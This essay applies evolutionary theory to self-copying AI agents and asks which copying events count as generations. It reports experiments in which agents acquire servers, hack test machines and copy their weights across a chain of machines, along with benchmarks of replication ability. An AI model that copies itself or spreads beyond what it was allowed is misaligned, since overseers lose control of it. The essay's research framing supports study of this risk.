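# Which events count as a generation in a self-copying AI agent lineage

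## What a self-copying agent consists of, and what a generation means

A self-copying AI agent is a running AI system that can start another working system like itself. It consists of a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds, plus the prompts, memory and code that let the model act, for instance by sending email or running programs. Once the copies make copies of their own, we can ask which agents descend from which and which kinds spread, as biologists do with organisms. The answers depend on what counts as a generation, which is less obvious for agents than for animals because an agent can edit its instructions, retrain its model or pick up habits from experience, sometimes while copying itself and sometimes not.

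The essay *personality self replicators*, published in early 2026 on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a simple imagined case. A user, Alice, sets up an agent called BobClaw with OpenClaw, free public software that turns a language model into an agent. She tells BobClaw to make a copy of itself with a cloud hosting company and goes to sleep. BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, downloads the OpenClaw code onto it, copies over the text files that hold its personality and starts the program. In the morning there are two agents with the same personality and much the same aims. Alice could delete either one and the other would keep running.

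### What an agent copies and what it gets from outside

To copy itself, BobClaw sent only its identity files, the small text files of instructions, persona and notes that distinguish one agent from others running on the same model and code. For an OpenClaw agent, these total about 50 kilobytes. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the academic research group Bau Lab, one of these files sets out the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. An agent that has run for some time also has a memory, which records what it has done and may include a to-do list. BobClaw could send the memory too, so that the copy would start from where its parent was that night, or leave it out and pass on only its character.

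The copy's other parts came from elsewhere. The code, tools and control flow around a model make up its scaffold (some researchers say "harness"). OpenClaw's scaffold has some 8,000 files, but BobClaw didn't need to send them because anyone can download them. It didn't send any weights either. It reaches its model through a paid interface, sending text to a company's servers and getting text back, and its copy does the same. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can take the weights with it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the weight file in one set of experiments at about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times the size of BobClaw's identity files. Hardware always comes from outside, and the money to pay for it usually does too.

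An agent can copy itself even if it fetches its code and rents its model. A virus also depends on outside machinery, using its host cell to make its proteins, yet it still has offspring. Tracing descent depends on where the differences between agents come from. If every agent downloads the same code from one public source, the differences must come from something else, such as their identity files.

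The line is not perfectly clear, however. If OpenClaw's developers change the public code on Tuesday, a copy that starts on Wednesday will start with newer code than its parent did, even if the copying worked correctly. When a company replaces the model behind its paid interface, parent and copy change at the same time, without any copying. These are changes in the agents' surroundings, like a change of climate for a plant, even though they strongly affect how the agents behave.

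### Generation, lineage and selection

In biology, a generation is one step from parent to offspring. If BobClaw is generation 0, its copy is generation 1 and a copy of that copy is generation 2. (The AI industry also uses the word for successive releases of a product. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "generation" or so later than Claude Opus 4 in this sense, which reflects a company's release schedule and doesn't imply a parent.) For agents, the step from parent to offspring requires a copying event, after which a new agent is running that can survive, fail or leave copies independently of its parent. An agent and all its descendants form a lineage. A single path through the lineage, such as from BobClaw to one great-grandchild, is a line of descent.

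An example illustrates the other terms. Suppose one of BobClaw's descendants starts with an extra line in its identity files telling it to always keep a month's server rent in reserve. This change to what passes from parent to offspring is a mutation. If the descendant's own copies also have the line, that is inheritance, and the line is a heritable difference, meaning a difference between agents that their descendants tend to share. Now suppose every agent shuts down at the end of each month, leaving three working descendants if it has the line and two if it does not. Those numbers are the agents' fitness, the count of working descendants over a stated interval. If the two groups start at equal size, agents with the line make up 60% of the population after one month and 69% after two. This is selection, a shift in a population that occurs because agents with some heritable trait leave more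 descendants than others.

Fitness in this sense does not imply merit. The essay on *personality self replicators* acknowledges that the definition is circular, as is usual in evolution: the agents that succeed in spreading are the ones that spread, whether through better planning, stronger motivation or skill at getting resources. A population can also change by chance rather than selection. When only a few agents exist, one failed server can remove half of them, whatever their files contain.

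In the example, the population reproduced in step and all the parents shut down together. Many annual plants live roughly like this, with each year's plants dying before the next year's come up. Generations are harder to count when parents and offspring live at the same time, as people do and as BobClaw did, since it was still running beside its copy in the morning.

Two populations each begin with one agent. In the first, every agent starts two copies each day and then shuts down. In the second, every agent starts one copy each day and keeps running. Both populations double daily, so each contains eight agents after three days. In the first, all eight belong to generation 3. In the second, the founder is generation 0, three agents belong to generation 1, three to generation 2 and one to generation 3, for an average of 1.5. The number of generations that have passed in the second population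 therefore depends on which agent's ancestry one traces.

The definition of a generation matters because evolutionary theory states its main quantities per generation. Mutation is the clearest example. Suppose one copying event in ten alters the identity files. In the first population, each unaltered agent leaves an average of 1.8 unaltered copies a day, so after three days about 5.8 (1.8 cubed) of the eight agents still match the founder. In the second population, each unaltered agent remains and adds an average of 0.9 unaltered copies a day, so about 6.9 (1.9 cubed) of the eight still match. An observer who counted each day as a generation would calculate a mutation rate of 10% for the first population, which is correct, and 5% for the second, where the true rate is also 10%.

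Counting generations in the wrong unit can cause a worse error than halving a number. Animal and plant breeders predict the response to selection with the formula R = h²S. S is the difference between the parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that reappears in the offspring. R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. If agents hold $10 in reserve on average, those that reproduce average $14, and half of the difference is inherited, then the offspring will average $12.

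The three agents in Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) made 707 edits to text files over 22 days, 71 of them to their memory files. Counting each edit as a generation would give hundreds of generations but no value for S, because the edits produced no offspring whose parents could be compared with the rest of the population. The formula therefore would not apply.

### What agents have copied so far

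In early 2025, the best evidence was that AI agents could do much of the work of copying themselves, but not all of it. That April, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the four abilities it says self-copying requires: obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy to run on new hardware, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of the hardware for long periods. UK AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% in 15 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded.

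No model could do every part. All failed the identity checks that financial services require, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running. One task family comes close to testing for generations, since the agent must make a copy that can then perform the same task. But UK AISI scored the abilities separately, and noted that a model that passed every part might still be unable to combine them.

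In another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B had direct access to the target machine and copied itself in 70% of attempts. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed that access in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed agents to gain access to another machine on a test network and install a working copy of their weights, prompts and scaffold there. They counted an attempt as a success when the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, and one running on the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47.

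In the most relevant result, the researchers gave one prompt to one agent on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. Each parent passed on the original prompt, the weights and the scaffold. The copies form a line of descent three generations long. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

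A copy that answers requests has not yet shown that it can reproduce. When the copying agent also had to launch its successor on the new machine, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. In a separate experiment, Air and colleagues restarted saved copies and set them to work. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, but the target also changed at each step, so it is unclear whether the copies became weaker from parent to offspring or the task became harder.

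The highest rate in the study, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, measures how often Claude set up a working agent that ran on a different model, Qwen, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Claude was therefore building a new kind of agent rather than copying itself. In some runs it also chose, unprompted, to download the public Qwen weights rather than transfer the file from the first machine. The new agent should be the same either way, which is another reason not to define descent by which files were transferred.

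Outside experts told Live Science that the researchers had ordered the models to replicate and had used deliberately weak machines, and that moving files of this size across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. These are good reasons not to expect such lineages in the wild from these models, but they do not contradict the finding that a copy can make a copy.

Smaller models would ease the problem of size. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the individual steps on cheap household devices but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed simplified tests from start to finish. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou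 and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026, with small agents that replicate their own weights possible soon after. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) adds that, in the same work, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Anthropic's researchers call that result an upper bound because the devices lacked a normal protection, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

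Critics go further and object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The strength of this objection depends on what the new device runs. If one model installs a different one, the critics are right, and the case resembles that of Claude and Qwen. If parent and copy both call the same remote model, the objection would also rule out BobClaw, even though BobClaw produced a second agent with all of its own abilities.

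Generations in the Palisade chain are also easy to count, since each agent passed on its weights, scaffold and prompt, and each step added an agent. Other events are harder to classify. An agent may copy its weights unchanged but give the copy different prompts, memory or scaffold. It may fine-tune the copy, which means changing its weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. It may train a new model and pass on only instructions. It may modify itself in place, which leaves no unaltered version running and adds no agent. It may also learn as it works and pass what it has learned to its copies. Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, in which a parent passes on traits it acquired during its life.

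## The test: a new agent, inherited differences and unequal success

A population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold, and none of them requires genes. Lewontin (1970) gave the most cited version of these conditions in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals must differ (variation). Individuals of different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents that contribute more to later generations must tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity).

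These conditions don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance. Lewontin points out that a correlation between parent and offspring is enough, whether it comes from chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture. Individuals also don't have to compete for a scarce resource. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population rises. BobClaw's descendants could therefore evolve with a 50-kilobyte folder of text as their means of inheritance, even if they had more servers than they needed.

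Molecules in a test tube can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying errors produced variants. With a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes, so the variant's share grew. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

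Lewontin's wording needs some correcting before it can be used as a test for agents. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. Suppose agents that keep a month's server rent in reserve leave more copies this month, and the copies keep a reserve too. The habit has spread, even if servers become free next month and every agent then does equally well.

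Godfrey-Smith also requires the trait to partly cause the difference in reproduction. The agent whose files first contained the line about rent might also have had a line telling it to sign its emails with a fish. Its copies would inherit both lines and both would spread, but selection would have favoured only the one about rent.

A measure of fitness also has to account for time. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types have the same number of offspring per parent, but after four days one A has become 16 and one B has become four. Counting an agent's working descendants over a stated interval captures this difference.

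Finally, offspring don't have to be exact copies. Richard Dawkins argued that selection requires replicators, his name for things that pass on their structure with high fidelity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives a counterexample in which a parent of size 0.75 leaves three offspring that average 0.85, and a parent of size 1 leaves four that average 0.9. Only a fifth of the difference between the parents reappears in their offspring, but the population's average size still rises, from 0.875 to about 0.879.

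### What counts as reproduction

All of this assumes that we can tell which individual is whose parent. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from the common-sense idea that reproduction makes a new individual, that some existing individual is mainly responsible for it, and that the two are of broadly the same kind. By this standard, BobClaw reproduces when it starts a second BobClaw, but not when it writes a report for Alice, because the report is an artefact.

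Common sense doesn't always settle whether a plant has reproduced or only grown. A strawberry plant sends out a runner, which takes root and becomes a new plant almost genetically identical to the old one. Some biologists call this growth because they think a new individual must be genetically new. One of them, Janzen, argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from a single fertilisation make up one large, scattered dandelion.

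Godfrey-Smith rejects the rule because bacteria plainly evolve, yet under the rule a bacterium that divided without mutating would only have grown. The same objection applies to agents, since an exact copy of BobClaw is a second agent even though it has no new characteristics.

The requirement that parent and offspring be of the same kind also allows for life cycles that pass through a different kind. A fern's spores grow into small plants that look nothing like a fern, and these in turn produce the familiar fern. An agent that builds a different kind of agent might likewise be halfway through a cycle, if that other kind eventually builds the first kind again.

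The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter standard in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* (2000). He holds that reproduction requires material overlap, meaning that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. When a cell divides, everything the two new cells start with comes from the old one. A photocopy of a painting has the painting's pattern but none of its matter, so Griesemer classes it as copying. If the canvas is torn in half, each half does overlap with the original, but this still isn't reproduction, because the parts that pass to the offspring must also enable it to develop. For Griesemer, developing means at least becoming able to reproduce.

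By this standard, BobClaw did not reproduce. When it sent its identity files to the rented server, no part of the first machine went with them. The signals caused the second machine to arrange its own storage in the same pattern, and Griesemer treats electronic communication as a case of this kind.

A file copy could meet the demand with some effort. Suppose an agent keeps its files on two identical drives, and a technician moves one of them to another computer and starts an agent from it. The new agent contains a part of the old one, but it has the same files, and so the same character and abilities, as it would if the files had been sent over the network. Griesemer rightly says that posting disks and sending data over the internet have different dynamics. That difference affects how quickly an agent can have offspring, but it would be odd if it also determined whether the agent had any.

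The demand for material overlap also faces a biological objection. When HIV infects a cell, the cell builds new virus particles out of its own materials, following a sequence that the parent virus supplied. The offspring need not contain any matter from the parent, yet HIV evolves. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction and concludes that the logic of Darwinism does not require material overlap.

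In *Scaffolded Development*, where a scaffold is outside help to a developing organism, Griesemer (2013) replied that HIV does qualify as a reproducer, and that its material relations with its offspring are more complex than Godfrey-Smith's distinction can capture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer also thinks that Godfrey-Smith read too much into the requirement of material overlap, and that his own main concern is that parents cause their progeny. If so, BobClaw passes because it caused its copy to exist. Even on the strict reading, Griesemer allows that things that merely copy may evolve and denies only that their evolution is biological. An account of agents doesn't need to call their evolution biological, so it doesn't need to require material overlap.

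Griesemer points out that few organisms can reproduce from the moment they begin. A new agent may also have to find money, passwords and a server before it can copy itself. He adds that a parent that sends only a blueprint relies heavily on the receiving end already being able to act on it. For example, BobClaw's text files would do nothing on a machine that could not download OpenClaw or reach a model.

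In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes AI lineages that replicate from AI systems that persist and accumulate changes without having descendants. He places today's large language models, which companies repeatedly retrain and update, in the second group. He warns that the blurred boundary between evolution and design makes it unclear what counts as reproduction for an AI system.

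### The Price equation

The conditions above determine whether selection can happen. To measure how much of a change is due to selection, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970.

Each agent in a population has a value, z, for some trait. Over some interval, each agent leaves w working descendants, whose average trait value differs from the agent's own by d. Z is the average of z over the original agents, and Z′ is the average over all the descendants.

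An agent with many descendants counts many times towards Z′. To allow for this, divide each agent's w by the population's average w. The result, v, is the agent's relative fitness: an agent with v = 1.5 has left one and a half times as many descendants as the average agent. We can then calculate Z′ from the original agents alone:

Z′ = average of v(z + d) = average of vz + average of vd

Subtracting Z from both sides gives the change in the average:

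Z′ − Z = (average of vz − Z) + average of vd

The part in brackets is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of v and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since v averages exactly 1, the product of the averages is just Z. So:

Z′ − Z = Cov(v, z) + average of vd

This is the Price equation. The selection term, Cov(v, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term, the average of vd, is the average difference between parents and their own offspring. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) notes that parents with few descendants add little to this term. The derivation uses no approximations, so the equation holds for any population.

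For example, let z be the share of income that an agent should save for server rent, as set in its identity files. Four agents have z values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, an average of 0.4. They leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 copies and then shut down. The average number of copies is 2, so their values of v are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The average of vz is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.5, so the selection term is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The new average also depends on whether copying changes z.

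| What happens to the copies | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are exact | +0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Every copy loses 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Every copy resets to 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

The installer might reset the agent's figure by overwriting it with a default. Copies of the low savers then gain 0.2 and copies of the high savers lose 0.2. The high savers have three times as many copies, so the transmission term is (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3) ÷ 4 = −0.1, which exactly cancels the selection term.

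Selection on saving can continue under only one of the two kinds of imperfect copying. The reset leaves all eight copies alike, so selection has no differences in saving to act on. When every copy instead loses 0.05, the copies of high savers still save more than the copies of low savers (0.55 against 0.15), so selection can act again. If high savers keep leaving three copies each and low savers one, the average rises slightly to 0.46 in the next round. It falls to about 0.44 in the round after that, because low savers have become too rare for their replacement to offset the 0.05 loss.

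A population can therefore satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example by Robert Brandon in which 12 individuals differ in wealth, the richer ones tend to have more offspring, and the heritability of wealth is 0.74. The next generation is no richer, because offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents.

The transmission term covers every source of difference between parent and offspring, including copying errors, deliberate edits and whatever the parent learned during its life. In organisms, genetic mutations are random and usually small. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects much larger changes when AI systems design their successors, which may have little in common with their designers after a single step.

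In Harris's model, average fitness need not rise. In the simplest case each system designs one successor, so there is nothing to select among, and fitness can decline towards zero. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, it approaches the highest reachable level when every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which roughly means starting a line of descendants just like itself. Faithful copying preserves what selection has favoured, as low mutation rates do in organisms.

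### Where the equation stops

We can't use the Price equation to decide which events are generations, because it works equally well for changes that involve no reproduction. Biologists usually apply it from one generation to the next, but *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the four things it needs: an ancestor population, a descendant population, a trait value for every member of each, and a mapping that assigns every descendant to an ancestor. Price thought of selection as distinct from reproduction and applied the idea to collections of inanimate objects.

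Suppose our four agents make no copies, but overnight each one edits its own files and lowers its saving by 0.05. If we treat each agent in the morning as the descendant of the same agent the night before, every v is 1, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is −0.05. The sum is correct even though no agent has had any offspring.

We can choose the interval just as freely. With exact copying at the same rates, two rounds take the average from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.56. We can apply the equation to each round and get selection terms of 0.10 and 0.06, or apply it once to the whole period and get 0.16. If the four parents keep running after one round of copying, the new average is 0.5 if we count only the eight copies as descendants, and about 0.47 if we also count each parent as a descendant of itself. All of these answers satisfy the equation. Godfrey-Smith makes the general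 point that once parents and offspring live at the same time, there is no natural smallest unit of evolutionary change, only shorter and longer intervals.

Later versions of the equation apply to even more cases. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) allows one descendant to consist of fractions of several ancestors, which would suit an agent that someone assembled from the files of two others. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) extends the method to a still broader class of mappings.

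The original equation does at least require every descendant to have an ancestor. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith removed even that restriction by adding a term for newcomers with no ancestor in the population. If two users each set up a new agent with a saving rate of 0.1, and these join the eight exact copies from our example, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.42. The extra term keeps the newcomers' effect separate from selection and transmission.

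This flexibility makes the equation good for measuring change once we have settled who descends from whom. To settle that, we have to examine what the event itself produced. The equation can't identify causes either, since its selection term is the same whether agents that save more leave more copies because of their savings or by luck.

### Three questions for every event

For any event that might count as a generation, we can ask:

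1. Does a new agent with its own fate result?
2. Does it carry differences that its own descendants will share?
3. Do those differences affect how many descendants it leaves?

If the answer to question 1 is yes, the event is a copying event, which is enough for a new generation. The answers to questions 2 and 3 determine whether selection can act on the resulting agents.

A backup that nobody has started can't yet succeed or fail on its own. Two agents that run on one server and share one memory folder are a borderline case, like strawberry plants still joined by a runner, because deleting that folder could disable both. Independence comes in degrees, and an agent can gain it after it starts.

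Question 2 asks whether the event passes on differences between agents, which it can do without creating new ones. Suppose five of ten agents have the line about keeping a rent reserve, and one of the five makes an exact copy of itself. The copy is identical to its parent but differs from the five agents without the line, and its own copies will too. If all ten agents had been identical, the copying would still have produced a new generation, but selection would have had no differences to act on.

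An agent can also create a difference without passing it on, by adding the line to its own files. The line is inherited only if a later copy includes it. An agent that changes the line while making a copy creates a difference and passes it on in the same step. A copy can also start with a difference that its own copies won't receive, such as a temporary password.

The answer to question 3 depends on the surroundings, as it did for the RNA variant whose resistance helped only when the chemical was present. An agent that pays for its own server may survive because a line in its files led it to save for the rent. If Alice is paying, the same line makes no difference to how many descendants the agent leaves.

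## Copying the weights without changing them

The simplest event to test is an exact copy, in which everything the parent passes on arrives unaltered. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can send the weight file to another machine, along with its scaffold, prompts and memory, and start the program there. Computers nearly always copy files without error, and the agent can check the copy with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.

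Once the copy is running, it can crash, run out of money or make copies of its own regardless of what happens to its parent, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The answer to question 2 is also yes if other kinds of agent exist, as with the line about the rent reserve, but the copying adds no new difference.

One exact copy may leave ten descendants and another none, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and one copy may run on a more reliable server than another. Selection can't build on these chance differences unless they leave some trace in the files that the next copies receive.

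### Selection without new variation

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a language model "does not evolve" if it replicates by copying its own file, because evolution needs variation and a perfect copy introduces none. This is true of a lineage that starts from one agent and never changes, since every agent still matches the founder even after a thousand generations of exact copying.

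In a mixed population, however, selection can change the proportions of the existing types even when every copy is exact. In the earlier example, agents without the line about rent leave two descendants per round and agents with it leave three. If all the descendants are exact copies, each founder without the line has 32 descendants after five rounds, and each founder with it has 243.

| Rounds | Share of the slower type | Share of the faster type | Average copies per agent |
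|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 2.60 |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | 2.69 |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | 2.88 |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | 2.98 |

The last column follows Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Harris derives from the Price equation. Without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. At the start the variance is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so the average rises by 0.1. As the faster type takes over, the variance shrinks and the rise slows. The average cannot pass 3, because no agent in the population leaves more than three copies.

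Hintze's statement therefore describes where a closed population ends up, but not what happens before then. A real population also need not be closed. Users who set up agents separately, with different models and instructions, would keep adding types even if no agent ever altered a copy.

Exact copying can also change which type wins. If one type leaves three copies and a rival leaves two, the first type wins when both copy themselves exactly. But if errors ruin half of the first type's copies and only a tenth of the rival's, the first has 1.5 working copies and the rival has 1.8, so the rival spreads at the first type's expense. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest because, if fitness is pictured as height, the winner sits on a low, broad hill where small changes do little harm. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

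### How exact copies keep a gain

Harris's model of self-designing AIs gives exact copying another role. Most offspring in the model are new designs rather than copies. The possible designs form a tree, with branches from each program to the successors it might design, and each branch has its own probability. Every program also has a fitness, which in the model is the amount of computing that people allot to its descendants. The number of agents running a program is multiplied by its fitness, and the result is divided among the branches according to their probabilities to give the next generation. For example, if 100 agents run a program with fitness 2 that designs program X three times in four and program Y otherwise, then 150 agents will run X and 50 will run Y.

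No path in the tree leads back to an earlier design. Harris justifies this by pointing to how many programs are possible. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. A mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one, but a system that redesigns its successor from scratch is very unlikely to reproduce its grandparent's code.

Parents don't persist in the model, so even a good design vanishes after one generation unless a successor reproduces it. This is why average fitness can fall towards zero.

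Giving every program some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, for instance by proposing itself, is not enough to fix this. A program with fitness 3 that copies itself one time in ten leaves an average of 0.3 copies, each of which leaves another 0.3, so the copies dwindle. Harris proves that this condition guarantees a minimum long-run growth rate for the population, but the minimum is low. If the chance is one in ten, it is one tenth of the highest reachable fitness. In one of Harris's examples, average fitness oscillates forever.

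A locked copy, by contrast, produces only copies of itself. If the program with fitness 3 makes a locked copy one time in ten, it again starts with an average of 0.3 copies, but that number triples each generation. After five more generations, the average is about 73. Without the lock, it would be less than 0.001.

This growth explains why locked copies bring average fitness to its highest reachable value when fitness has an upper limit. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 3, and every program has a one in ten chance of making a locked copy. Locked copies with fitness above 2.8 form a group, and the population outside it grows by a factor of at most 2.8 per generation. Programs with fitness of 2.8 or less can't grow faster than that, and a fitter unlocked program puts at least a tenth of its offspring into the group, leaving at most 2.7 outside. Inside the group, at least one locked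 line grows by a factor of more than 2.8 per generation, so the group's share of the population approaches 100%. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 2.8 and 3.

The population therefore ends up consisting almost entirely of exact copiers, but those copiers didn't discover anything. In another of Harris's examples, a single line of designers reaches fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, leaving locked copies at every step. The designers' share of the population shrinks toward zero, but copies of later, better designs eventually replace every locked line, and average fitness approaches 1. The copies preserve each gain long enough for selection to spread it, and the few remaining designers produce the next one.

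If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails because new designs can repeatedly be so successful that they swamp all earlier copies. If many of such a design's successors are useless, they will make up a large part of the next generation.

Harris also counts a locked copy as a new generation, placing it one level below its parent in the tree even though the two have the same fitness and the same future. After ten steps the whole population belongs to generation 10, including agents whose line has not changed since generation 1.

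### When copying the weights introduces errors

Hintze tested what happens when weights pass directly from parent to offspring but are copied inexactly. Each agent was a tiny language model with 10,761 weights, whereas the models in the Palisade experiments have billions. When prompted, it wrote a short program. Control software ran this program, which loaded the parent's weights, changed some at random and saved the result as the offspring. The offspring inherited the weights but not the text of the program, which it had to write for itself.

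The program also contained a table of moves for a simple game where the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player's sensors have a blind spot in the middle, so the player can't always tell the sizes apart from one look and needs memory to play well. The first agent's table handled 40 of 80 test blocks correctly. Each additional block handled correctly multiplied an agent's expected number of offspring by 1.2, while an agent whose program didn't work had no offspring.

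Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 agents at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so copies would have averaged about one altered weight, and roughly a third would have been exact. At the lowest rate, 3 in a million, about 97% of copies would have been exact.

At every mutation rate, the agents that could still reproduce got slightly better at the game and then stalled at an average of 57 to 60% correct, though a player without any memory can reach 77.5%. Meanwhile, a growing share of agents lost the ability to copy themselves, and most populations at the highest mutation rate died out. The copying code took up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that each agent wrote, so a mutation that changed the text usually damaged that code. In the same study, a lineage of retrained models that varied only its table of moves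 reached a perfect score in 107 steps, so the game itself was not the obstacle.

Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, nearly every working agent had come to write a hash sign and a zero in the middle of the line of code that altered the weights. Python ignores the rest of a line after a hash sign, so the weights passed to the offspring unchanged. The change spread because an agent that makes only exact copies loses no offspring to fatal errors. Selection had raised copy fidelity, the share of an agent's offspring that are exact copies, to 100%.

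Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving any agent identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 further populations died out, some because harmful mutations piled up and others because too few offspring differed from their parents.

These results concern blind changes to a very small network in which most of the output is needed for copying. Hintze tried few other settings and leaves open whether a better design could adapt without destroying itself. A large model might tolerate small random changes better, but the experiment didn't test this. It does show that exact copying can arise and spread through selection without anyone intending it.

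Hintze infers that evolution among such agents may limit itself, because a language model, unlike an organism, can set its mutation rate to zero. That follows for an isolated lineage. But if other lineages keep changing, a lineage that copies itself exactly can still lose to a better design, as the locked lines do in Harris's example.

### Whether identical copies are one individual

Exact copies raise the earlier question again of whether a plant has reproduced or only grown. Gorelick (2012) points out that population biology needs a systematic way to distinguish individuals and generations, and that clones make this hard. Botanists still call it "clonal growth" when a plant splits into physically independent units, as Franklin, Alpert and colleagues do in their review, *Next-Gen Plant Clonal Ecology*.

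The botanist John Harper introduced two terms for units we might count. A ramet is a separate shoot, bush or tree that another one produced without seed. A genet is everything that has developed from a single fertilised egg. Thousands of trunks in an aspen grove may be ramets of a single genet. If we treat the genet as the individual, a new trunk is growth rather than offspring.

Godfrey-Smith explains why this view is attractive. An aspen's trunks are joined underground at the roots, much as an oak's branches are joined above ground, and it shouldn't matter whether we can see the join. Violets spread in a similar way, but through thin runners that break easily. Janzen (1977) goes further and counts scattered dandelions as parts of one individual, even though they grow from separate seeds. Janzen takes the same view of aphids, which reproduce without mating for part of the year. On this view,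 a large individual's parts can be scattered, so a thousand exact copies of BobClaw would be one large agent, and Palisade's chain from Canada to India would contain no generations.

Janzen's argument assumes that the members of a clone are genetically identical, but in real aphids they are not. *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a 'super-organism'* (Loxdale, 2008) describes a laboratory study of grape phylloxera, an insect related to aphids. Over 15 generations of asexual reproduction, 123 of the 156 insects tested showed at least one mutation. Another species, the spotted alfalfa aphid, probably reached the United States as one or a few asexual founders and soon developed resistance to insecticides. *Rapid changes in clonal lines* (Loxdale, 2003) suggests that biologists might find differences between all members of a clone if they examined enough of the genome.

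This answer doesn't work for agents, because a copied file can be identical to the original. Janzen's argument therefore fits exact copies of software better than it fits aphids, and a reply to it can't depend on differences between the copies.

The copies are separate because they have different fates. If Alice deletes BobClaw, its copy keeps running. *Plant individuality* (Clarke 2012) notes that a genet dies only if all its ramets die, and that some botanists think plants spread out for this reason, since a single fire or flood is then less likely to kill them all. Spreading out gives this protection only because each ramet can live or die without the others. Godfrey-Smith adds that reproduction concerns particular things, not types, and that two duplicates are still two things. Human identical twins, for example, are two people.

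Counting whole clones would also hide selection. If the example with two types of agent starts with one founder of each, there are still two clones after five rounds, even though one type has grown from 50% of the agents to 88%.

Harper's own method avoids this by tracking each clone's size. The size at the next count is the present size plus the births of new parts minus the deaths. Botanists who treat the genet as the individual use this growth to estimate fitness, because they expect a clone with more shoots to produce more seed. Clarke points out that the method fails for a plant that never reproduces sexually, because it gives the plant zero fitness however far it spreads. In Florida, every specimen of the waterweed *Hydrilla verticillata* is female, so the plant never reproduces sexually there, yet it chokes waterways across the state. A line of agents that only made exact copies would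 likewise score zero, even if it occupied a million servers.

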